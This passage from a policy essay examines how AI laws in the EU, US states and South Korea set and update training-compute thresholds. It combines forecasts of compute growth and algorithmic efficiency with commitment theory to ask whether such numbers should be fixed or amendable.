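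This procedure could raise the effective threshold considerably. As the best models improve, it becomes easier to argue that a model barely above 10^25 is unremarkable, and the Commission could exempt such models one by one without adopting a delegated act. Developers would have to prove each case, and they couldn't be sure of the outcome when planning a training run. Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold, but they have no vote on these decisions.

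### From a cabinet secretary to state legislatures

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the secretary of commerce to define which models companies had to report to the government, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The secretary first had to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a default threshold of 10^26 applied, with a lower default of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

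No one outside the executive branch had to approve a change. The secretary of commerce had more discretion than any other official or body described here, but the next president could revoke the order that granted it. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 for training runs, left out the separate 10^23 figure for biological models and narrowed the definition of the computing clusters that owners would have to report. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In a separate export rule of January 2025, the department also tried a threshold that moved with the most compute-intensive open models.

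The version of California's SB 1047 that legislators sent to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, would have required regular updates to its compute threshold. Late amendments abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its task to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which had to issue regulations updating the threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, 10^26 would have stayed in force until it acted. The bill's other test, a training cost of more than $100 million, could change only with inflation. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted to a panel advising the state, wrote that the bill's final draft had no way of updating apart from an adjustment for inflation. This is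 incorrect for the compute threshold, but they may have been referring to the cost test.

SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, moved the decision back to the legislature. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and send the legislature its recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027. The department must consider comparable federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments, and it must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. It can only recommend changes to the definitions, and making them requires a new law.

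New York's RAISE Act reached nearly the same result by a different process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, which closed part of the gap in the Commission's counting rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments added California's revenue test and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, effective 1 January 2027. The 10^26 figure remains in the statute. The office can make rules to carry out the act but does not appear to have authority to change that figure, so changing it would require another vote of the legislature.

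A statute can change quickly when the governor and legislators want it to. Before the RAISE Act had applied to anyone, New York amended the act's test for which companies it covers. One state legislature can change a number in a statute far more easily than two rival governments can reopen a treaty.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to manage risks in AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level that the government sets by presidential decree. The decree sets this level at 10^26 and adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Korean trigger is narrower than the European one both because of these conditions and because its compute threshold is ten times higher.

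To change the figure, the Ministry of Science and ICT drafts an amendment to the decree and normally opens it to public comment. The State Council, the country's cabinet, then deliberates on it, and the president issues it. The National Assembly receives the decree and can tell the government that it conflicts with the act, but unlike the European Parliament, it has no veto. To overturn a new figure, the Assembly would have to amend the act.

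| Law | Figure | Cap or trigger | Updater | Procedure | Who can block | Changes made so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Trigger | European Commission | Delegated act after expert consultation; objection period of three to six months | Parliament or Council | None in force by 27 July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Trigger | Secretary of commerce | New definition after consulting other departments | The president | None before revocation in January 2025 |
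| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, with training cost above $100 million | Trigger | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models | Never in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Trigger | State legislature | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology, then a new statute | Either house; governor, subject to override | None; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
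| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Trigger | State legislature | New statute | Either house; governor, subject to override | Number unchanged; company test rewritten before taking effect |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with two further conditions | Trigger | President and State Council | Amended presidential decree | No outside veto; the Assembly can amend the act | None known |

### Deadlines, limits and expertise

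Arnold and Bernardo regard updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI law, because they expect any compute figure to become obsolete by default. They take seriously three objections to letting an agency change the figure. Companies may be unable to plan if it changes unpredictably, the agency may extend the law to systems that legislators did not intend to cover, and it may lack the staff and knowledge to choose a good figure. In response, they propose reviews at predictable intervals, a clause stating which models any future figure is meant to cover, and enough money and access to experts for whoever updates it.

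Of these laws, only SB 1047 combined a yearly deadline for reviewing the compute threshold with the power to change it. SB 53 kept only the deadline. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power but deliberately sets no deadline, even though it requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year. With a deadline, the Commission could still leave the threshold unchanged, but it would have to explain why in public. It can now avoid explaining by saying that its review continues.

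A purpose clause can make it hard for a regulator to lower a threshold, even for safety reasons. Arnold and Bernardo suggest wording that would confine updates to covering the most advanced models in at least one domain, or those that substantially increase a specified risk. Under the first criterion alone, an agency would have trouble lowering its threshold to cover models trained with less compute once they had acquired a dangerous capability, because they would no longer be the most advanced. The second criterion would leave that option open. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities resembles the first, so if the Commission wanted to lower its threshold for safety reasons, it would have to argue that the newly covered models matched the current best.

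The AI Office has been slow to gain expertise. It announced a lead scientific adviser only as enforcement began, two years after the EU's AI Act entered into force. California has given its review to the department that runs the state government's computer systems. SB 53 requires that department to hear from outsiders, including the companies whose models the definition covers.

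## How a fixed compute figure goes out of date

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold outdated, one by making it too low and the other by making it too high. Developers put more compute into their largest models each year, so the threshold covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold can match what only models above it could do when lawmakers chose it. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and both trends have become important in the three years since.

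### Two formulas

The frontier (the most compute-intensive models at a given date) grows at a compound rate:

F(t) = F₀ × g^t

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, the largest runs will be about 90 times bigger three years after lawmakers set a threshold. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore began at about a fifth of the compute of the largest run, and after ninetyfold growth it would be less than a four-hundredth.

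Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, follows a formula for decay:

C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

C₀ is the compute that the capability needed at the start, and h is the number of years it takes for that requirement to halve. If it halves every nine months, h is 0.75 and three years contain four halvings. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then take a sixteenth of that in 2026, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the European threshold.

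### The measured rates

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a statistics page updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest runs become 125 times bigger in three years. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would make them 64 to 216 times bigger. Fivefold annual growth from Gemini Ultra would lead to runs of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

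No run that large is publicly known. The largest known run in 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, ten times Gemini Ultra's total. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap, because developers often don't publish enough for anyone to estimate their compute. But growth may also have slowed. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. A regulator that raised the European figure fivefold a year since 2023 would now have a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27, above every training run of publicly known size.

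As hardware gets cheaper, smaller companies can also afford training runs that reach a fixed threshold, even if the largest runs stop growing. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a 10^25 run cost less than a third of what they did three years earlier.

Estimates of efficiency gains are much further apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times between six and eight months. Ho's best guess is a faster, tenfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, counting post-training (the further training after a model's main run), with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI, which drafted the 10^24 cap, puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models of 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually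 be 60× per Year* (2025). The experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year for large runs.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Halving time | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end of range | 12 months | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 10 months | 9 × 10^23 |
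| 2.5-fold | Worked example above | 9 months | 6 × 10^23 |
| 2.8-fold to 4-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 8 to 6 months | 4 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 10^22 |
| 16-fold to 60-fold | MIRI | 3 to 2 months | 2 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^19 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end of range | 2.1 months | 8 × 10^19 |

The fastest rates are hard to believe as a three-year trend. A single A100 chip performs 8 × 10^19 operations in about three days at its rated speed, and anyone is very unlikely to match a 2023 frontier model with so little compute. Even without those rates, the estimates differ too much for a regulator to calculate a corrected threshold from them.

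The estimates differ mainly because the data are thin. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast the requirement falls. A single pair of models can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of more than 200 million. Other researchers fit a statistical model to compute, capability and date, and usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Ho accepts that this false assumption could have made one of his own estimates up to nine times too fast.

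Gains in training efficiency may not benefit all developers equally. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested key inventions from those years in small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain, and their survey of other work added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest seems to appear only at large scale. In Ho's account of their results, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, which is 100,000 times less compute.

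If the pattern holds, better algorithms help the largest developers most, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls more slowly for people with little compute than a single halving time implies. Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and small developers can benefit from that more easily, especially when a larger model produces the data.

### How many models exceed the threshold

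*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses growth in AI compute to forecast how many released models will exceed a given threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning started with all the compute used for AI and worked down to individual models. Historical data suggested that the total grows 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast based on chip supply and data-centre spending suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a combined estimate of 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

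Kumar and Manning divided the training share among models using a pattern in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023. Models in each tenfold size range received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as those in the range below, so most compute went to models near the frontier. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra received 90 percent of the compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue, let the largest run use between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute, and ran the simulation a thousand times. The table gives the median cumulative number of models, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

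| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

More models cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before, although the percentage growth slows. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay reaching a similar number of models by only about two years, since the forecast is for 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028.

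Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90 percent intervals. However, they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens the test. The database includes only notable models, such as those with many citations or a training cost above $1 million, so the medians are probably too low.

The number of models covered by EU law could be higher or lower than the forecast. Some of the forecast models will be available only in China or will have reached the European market before the rules began, and the rules may discourage some releases. The forecast also doesn't subtract models that developers have withdrawn. However, it leaves out companies that modify an existing model, which may acquire duties of their own.

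Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The newest entries date from mid-2025, when the forecast would have been about 34, halfway between 23 and 45. The forecast was therefore on course at that point, but the list is too old to show whether the total reached 77 in 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's figure of 24 is close to Epoch AI's 30, but both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement adds little confidence.

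Training compute has also become harder for outsiders to estimate. Only 9 of the 33 entries on the list have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate, and 8 have no figure. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, this method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The European Commission is better placed because developers must notify it, but it also starts from the developers' own estimates.

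### Where else capability comes from

Distillation can make a model's recorded training compute an almost useless guide to its capability. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Ho points out that the saving is partly a matter of accounting, since somebody had to train the larger model first. Under the Commission's counting rules, a distilled model can be far below the threshold while performing nearly as well as a larger model far above it.

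Distillation helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. A developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can use it to produce a copy that takes less compute to train, but not to reach a level of capability that no existing model has reached. A capability will therefore usually appear first in models trained with more compute than the threshold, and soon afterwards in models trained with less.

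Reinforcement learning has let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. A developer has a model attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems, and adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. From September 2024, developers used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models reduced the training compute needed for a given result on some science and mathematics tests about tenfold. OpenAI kept GPT-5's compute down by using a smaller model and doing much more reinforcement learning after initial training. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three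 of four measures and identified reasoning models as the cause.

Operations spent on reinforcement learning count towards the European total, but 10^25 operations divided between ordinary training and reinforcement learning can produce a much more capable model than the same number did in 2023. This shift may slow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the pace at the time for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity. After that, further expansion would have to increase total training compute, which a compute threshold does measure.

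A training compute figure excludes the compute spent when the model is used. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so if it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, the answer takes about 10^16 operations. A user can often get a better result from the same model by paying for ten times as much reasoning, or for many attempts from which the most common answer is chosen. A regulator that evaluates the model on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a user with a larger one can do with it.

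### Whether a compute threshold still works

One possible conclusion is that lawmakers should give up on compute thresholds. Training compute no longer ranks even the leading models reliably. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Nobody can predict to within a factor of ten how much compute a given capability will need in three years. A fixed number therefore burdens a growing list of ordinary models, while a capable distilled model or a specialised chemistry tool goes unexamined.

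Heim and Koessler answer that the number is only a first filter, and Kumar and Manning agree. The filter has to select a group of models that is likely to include the most dangerous ones, but it doesn't have to rank them, and compute is still related closely enough to capability for that. Epoch AI inferred training compute from test scores to within an average factor of 2.2, which it could not have done if the two were no longer closely related, though it did not try this with reasoning models. Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also give the filter some support, because if better algorithms work best in large training runs, the developers with the most compute will usually reach a new capability first.

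How much warning this gives a regulator can be put as a formula:

W = log(F / T) / log(a)

The time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in models below the threshold depends on the frontier model's compute, the threshold, and the yearly efficiency gain. Grok 4's total training compute is 50 times the European threshold. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the Commission would have about three and a half years before the capability appeared below the threshold. At tenfold it would have 20 months, and at fiftyfold one year. Distillation can shorten the interval considerably, since the later model is trained on the frontier model's outputs.

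The filter argument is convincing for a trigger if the regulator acts on what it learns from the large models before others can reproduce them cheaply, and if it has enough staff for the growing number of models above the line. The argument gives little support to a cap, which has no second stage. Even for a trigger, it doesn't cover specialised models, which may never have had a larger predecessor for the regulator to examine.

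### Which way to move the number

A regulator has to multiply its threshold by g each year to keep pace with the frontier, or divide it by a each year to hold capability constant. Two regulators with these different aims could both have started from 10^25 in December 2023. If the frontier grew fivefold a year and efficiency improved at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the first regulator would need a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 three years later, and the second would need 10^22. These figures differ by a factor of 125,000 because the regulators' aims differ, not because either made a mistake.

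A threshold left unchanged exempts increasingly capable models each year, even as the number of models above it grows. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute", the number of operations a new model's training would have taken in an earlier year. At a tenfold yearly gain, a run of exactly 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 10^28 operations in 2023. At the slow end of Ho's range, it is equivalent to 8 × 10^25, still more than Gemini Ultra's training compute.

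The case for raising a compute threshold is mostly about workload and fairness. By Kumar and Manning's medians, moving the European threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would reduce the number of models above it from 77 to 24. A small company would no longer have the same duties as the makers of models fifty times larger. Raising the threshold also fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. Kumar and Manning mention the alternative of keeping the threshold, lightening the duties for less risky models and hiring more staff. They also find that a threshold tied to the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year.

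Those medians don't show that raising the threshold to 10^26 would shorten the Commission's warning. With Grok 4 as the frontier and a tenfold yearly gain, the warning would fall from 20 months to about 8. Many of the 53 models that would drop out are probably more capable than anything on sale when the Act's negotiators chose 10^25.

A compute cap meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, because a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after newer models overtook it. A cap on kilotons needs no such adjustment. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency would let developers reach the capability of a banned 10^24 model at the 10^22 monitoring line within two years. With a threefold yearly gain, they would need a little over four. A ban would slow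 research and might slow these gains too, but inspectors could not assume that it had stopped them.

A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. A year-long training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about a thousand A100 chips, but a run of 10^22 FLOP needs only one. Inspectors can find a data centre, but a cap low enough to cover single chips would apply to universities and hobbyists, many of them doing harmless work. A compute cap can therefore limit capability only until the necessary hardware becomes too common to monitor.

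The same reasoning applies to a trigger if its purpose is to find dangerous capabilities wherever they appear. To both track the frontier and catch those capabilities as they spread, a law needs two thresholds, one rising and one falling, or a single threshold and another way to cover models below it. The AI Act takes the second approach by letting the Commission designate individual models. If the Commission raises its threshold without using that power more often, it will follow the frontier more closely but see less of what smaller developers can do.

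## What a fixed number gains in predictability and credibility

Nobody gains by lobbying to change a threshold if everyone knows that lobbying will fail. Most of the theory behind this argument for fixed numbers comes from work on bargaining, monetary policy and treaties.

### Numbers that people settle on

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He had 42 people call heads or tails in a game they could win only by matching an unseen partner, and 36 chose heads. When he asked for any positive number, about two-fifths wrote 1. People expected others to pick these answers, though neither was better than the alternatives.

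Schelling thought that open bargaining often works in the same way, because both sides would usually prefer any of several settlements to none. A negotiator who demands 60 percent and retreats to 50 can plausibly stop there. After a retreat to 49, the other side will expect further concessions, because nothing marks 49 as a stopping place. Even if the original reason for a conspicuous figure may be weak, its defenders can still argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

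Zero is the most conspicuous limit. Schelling argued that both sides in the Second World War could observe a rule of no poison gas without negotiating it, while a rule of some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. The 150-kiloton limit did not stand out in the same way, and 100 would have been a rounder number. It became conspicuous only once Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it, which may have helped both governments keep to it before ratification.

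Compute thresholds are usually powers of ten, which are easy to settle on. California, New York and South Korea all use 10^26, the figure in the 2023 US order, even though President Trump revoked that order. A legislator who proposed 3 × 10^26 would have had to justify the factor of 3. But powers of ten are far apart. If the European Commission raised its threshold to the next power of ten, more than two-thirds of the models now above the threshold would fall below the new one, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast. If it chose a smaller increase, people would ask why it had stopped there.

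### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained what people gain from a number. A rule, in Kaplow's terms, settles what the law requires before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide this afterwards. A good rule takes lawmakers more work to write, but drivers can then learn it easily and courts can apply it easily. Kaplow concluded that rules make most sense for conduct that happens often, because the work of writing the rule is done once for many cases.

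A numerical threshold lets thousands of smaller developers confirm that the law does not apply to them by multiplying a few figures before training begins. Under a bare standard such as "high-impact capabilities", some would have to pay for tests and legal advice to learn the same thing. This is a better reason to prefer a number than the frequency of runs above 10^25 FLOP, which are rare, with only a few dozen publicly known.

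Kaplow argued that simplicity causes the problem people often raise with rules, which is that they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. He added that lawmakers could write a complex rule to match a complex standard. A compute threshold could likewise take account of training data or a model's purpose, but it would then be harder to apply.

An amendable threshold is still a rule on any given day, so Kaplow's distinction does not settle whether a number should be fixed. A developer starting a short training run can rely on an amendable threshold almost as well as on a fixed one. The difference matters to a company planning a data centre that will open in two or three years. Regulators could remove much of the company's uncertainty by giving long notice of a change, or by applying a lower threshold only to training that starts after they announce it. But notice would not deter a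 company from investing in the hope that the regulator will give way.

### A promise the regulator will want to break

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described that problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government does not want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. They build houses, and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best available decision at each stage and still ends up with the result it wanted to avoid.

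Their general argument, in simplified form, concerns how a later policy affects welfare:

dS/dπ₂ = ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₁) × (dx₁/dπ₂)

S is social welfare, π₂ is the later policy, and x₁ is what people did earlier because they expected that policy. The first term on the right is the policy's effect on welfare with earlier decisions held fixed, and the product that follows is its effect through those decisions. A policymaker planning from the start counts both effects, while one who decides afresh later counts only the first because x₁ can no longer change. The two plans therefore differ whenever expectations of the later policy influence earlier behaviour in a way that affects welfare.

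A compute cap can create the same difficulty. Suppose a cluster of AI chips costs a developer 10 units of money to build, and earns 15 if the regulator later raises the cap and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a rise is p, the developer expects to earn 15p, so it builds if p is above two-thirds.

Suppose also that the regulator counts the developer's earnings as a benefit to society and puts the added risk from larger models at 8.

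| Outcome | Developer's profit | Regulator's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster built, cap raised | 5 | −3 |
| Cluster built, cap kept | −10 | −10 |

The regulator would prefer that the cluster never be built, which would give it a payoff of 0. But once the cluster exists, the 10 spent on it can't be recovered, and keeping it idle would give up earnings of 15 to avoid a risk of 8, so the regulator raises the cap. The developer foresees this, treats p as 1 and builds the cluster, leaving the regulator with −3 (15 − 10 − 8).

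The same thing happens for any risk between 5 and 15. The cluster is not worth building if the risk is above 5, because its earnings would not cover both its cost and the risk, but once built, it is worth running if the risk is below 15. The width of this range equals the developer's unrecoverable spending, so a regulator will want to break more of its promises when clusters are more expensive.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommended institutions that make rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years. Such a delay would work well against the developer in the example, even if the regulator were certain to give in. AI chips have recently improved by about 49 percent in performance per dollar each year, and at that rate the same cluster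 would cost about 4.5 two years later. The developer would do better to wait, so there would be no idle cluster to put pressure on the regulator. But the delay would also prevent a regulator from quickly correcting a mistaken cap.

### When a rival has to agree

Now suppose the cap is in a treaty and a rival government must consent to any increase. The home regulator still wants to raise the cap once the cluster exists, but the developer can no longer count on an increase. If the chance that the rival will agree is one-half, the cluster's expected earnings are 7.5, less than its cost. The developer does not build, and the regulator gets its preferred outcome because it cannot raise the cap alone. Schelling had made the same point about bargaining, where a party may gain by visibly giving up its freedom to concede.

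A weak veto can be worse than none, because it may not stop the developer from building the cluster but can still leave it idle. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of consenting, the developer expects to earn 12 and builds. The regulator then has an 80 percent chance of −3 and a 20 percent chance of −10, an average of −4.4.

The rival may not consent, because it shares the risk of larger models but doesn't pay for the idle cluster. This may change if its own companies have also built clusters, since both governments will then want a higher cap and can grant each other permission. Developers in both countries may expect this. Requiring foreign consent is therefore a strong commitment only while the two governments want different things, or while each worries more about the other's larger models than about its own unused chips.

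A statute gives weaker protection than a treaty, because legislators may be as reluctant as regulators to leave an expensive data centre idle in their own country. But legislators usually take longer than regulators to change the number, and the delay can be enough to deter someone whose chips lose value in the meantime.

### Which assumptions matter

The example's weakest assumption is that the cluster is worthless under the cap. Real clusters can train smaller models and run existing ones for paying users. If the cluster could earn 8 that way, raising the cap would add only 7 to its earnings, less than the added risk of 8. The regulator would then keep the cap even without a treaty, and the developer would not spend 10 to earn 8. If permitted uses brought in 11, the developer would build anyway, and the regulator would still have no reason to raise the cap. The problem is therefore worst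 for specialised hardware, or for clusters so large that only a forbidden training run would cover their cost.

The regulator also acts as if it will never face another developer. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a policymaker's concern for its reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Keeping the first cluster idle makes the regulator 7 worse off than giving in, but 3 better off in each later round if it convinces other developers not to build. If later rounds are not discounted, the gains exceed the initial loss after three of them. An official who expects to leave office before then has less reason to keep the cluster idle.

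The example also assumes that nobody learns anything new about risk. If later research shows that the added risk is only 2, building and running the cluster would be worth 3 overall, but a cap that nobody can raise would prevent it. How much flexibility a society should give up for commitment depends on how likely such discoveries are, and they are far more likely for AI than they were for underground explosions.

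This argument applies mainly to caps. Raising a trigger such as the EU's saves a company compliance costs, but the company can use its data centre either way. Developers still have reason to lobby for a higher trigger, but they can't force a regulator to choose between raising it and wasting a data centre. None of the numbers now in AI law is a cap, so the strongest argument for fixing a number applies mostly to proposed rules.

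### Europe's argument over fixed dates

The European Union recently had to choose between a fixed rule and one that the European Commission could adjust, though the dispute was about dates, not compute. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products had until August 2027. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

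In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these duties begin after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available. They would begin six months after that decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products. The Commission could not delay them past 2 December 2027 for the listed uses or 2 August 2028 for products, when they would begin even without a decision.

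Governments objected within weeks that the plan lacked clear criteria, predictability and enough involvement of national authorities, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*. In December, Denmark, which then chaired the Council, asked the other governments whether they accepted the mechanism, wanted a stronger role in it or preferred dates that did not depend on support measures, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025). By late January the next chair, Cyprus, had proposed fixed dates, citing "legal certainty and predictability for the market" in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026).

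The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the governments' reasons. Germany agreed that companies needed standards first, but thought the Commission's mechanism "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the mechanism stayed, Germany wanted published criteria and a larger role for national governments, which would do most of the enforcement. Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, and Estonia wanted deadlines to be "clear and fixed, rather than flexible". Austria preferred to keep the original date and delay only the penalties, so that authorities could give guidance in the meantime.

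Parliament's committees agreed by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They also gave predictability and legal certainty as their reasons (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*).

Business groups disagreed about fixed dates. The German AI Association complained that companies could not plan around a decision left entirely to the Commission's discretion. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, also asked for fixed dates in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026). According to the European Parliament's research service, SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards. A small firm gains little from knowing when a duty starts if it does not yet know how to comply.

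The final text, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), has no Commission trigger. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, whether or not the standards are ready. A recital says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in good time. The same law left the Commission free to change the 10^25 threshold, so lawmakers did not object to Commission discretion in general. They may have thought that a compute figure, unlike a starting date, needs technical updating.

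This is decent evidence that governments and companies value predictability, but many of them also wanted more time. Companies that asked for certainty also got the longest available delay, because the fixed dates were the latest ones that the Commission's plan allowed. If that plan had taken effect on 27 July 2026, with an immediate decision on standards, the duties could have begun about ten months earlier for the listed uses and a year earlier for products. Germany's position is stronger evidence, because it asked for a fixed twelve-month extension for both groups. For the listed uses, that extension would have ended in August 2027, four months before the latest date in the Commission's plan.

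The dispute also shows how little companies can rely on a date in a statute. The August 2026 date was fixed too, but legislators replaced it six days before it arrived. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, and those that had counted on a delay were right. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have some reason to expect another postponement, and acting on that expectation will make one more likely.

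### The case for planned revision

A number may look credible only because nobody wants to change it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties often reflects shallow commitments, which require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. In the cluster example, a cap high enough to permit the developer's training run could last for decades because nobody would press to change it, but it would prevent none of the risk. The 150-kiloton limit has lasted partly for this reason. A fixed compute cap's credibility would be tested only when someone had a strong incentive to exceed it.

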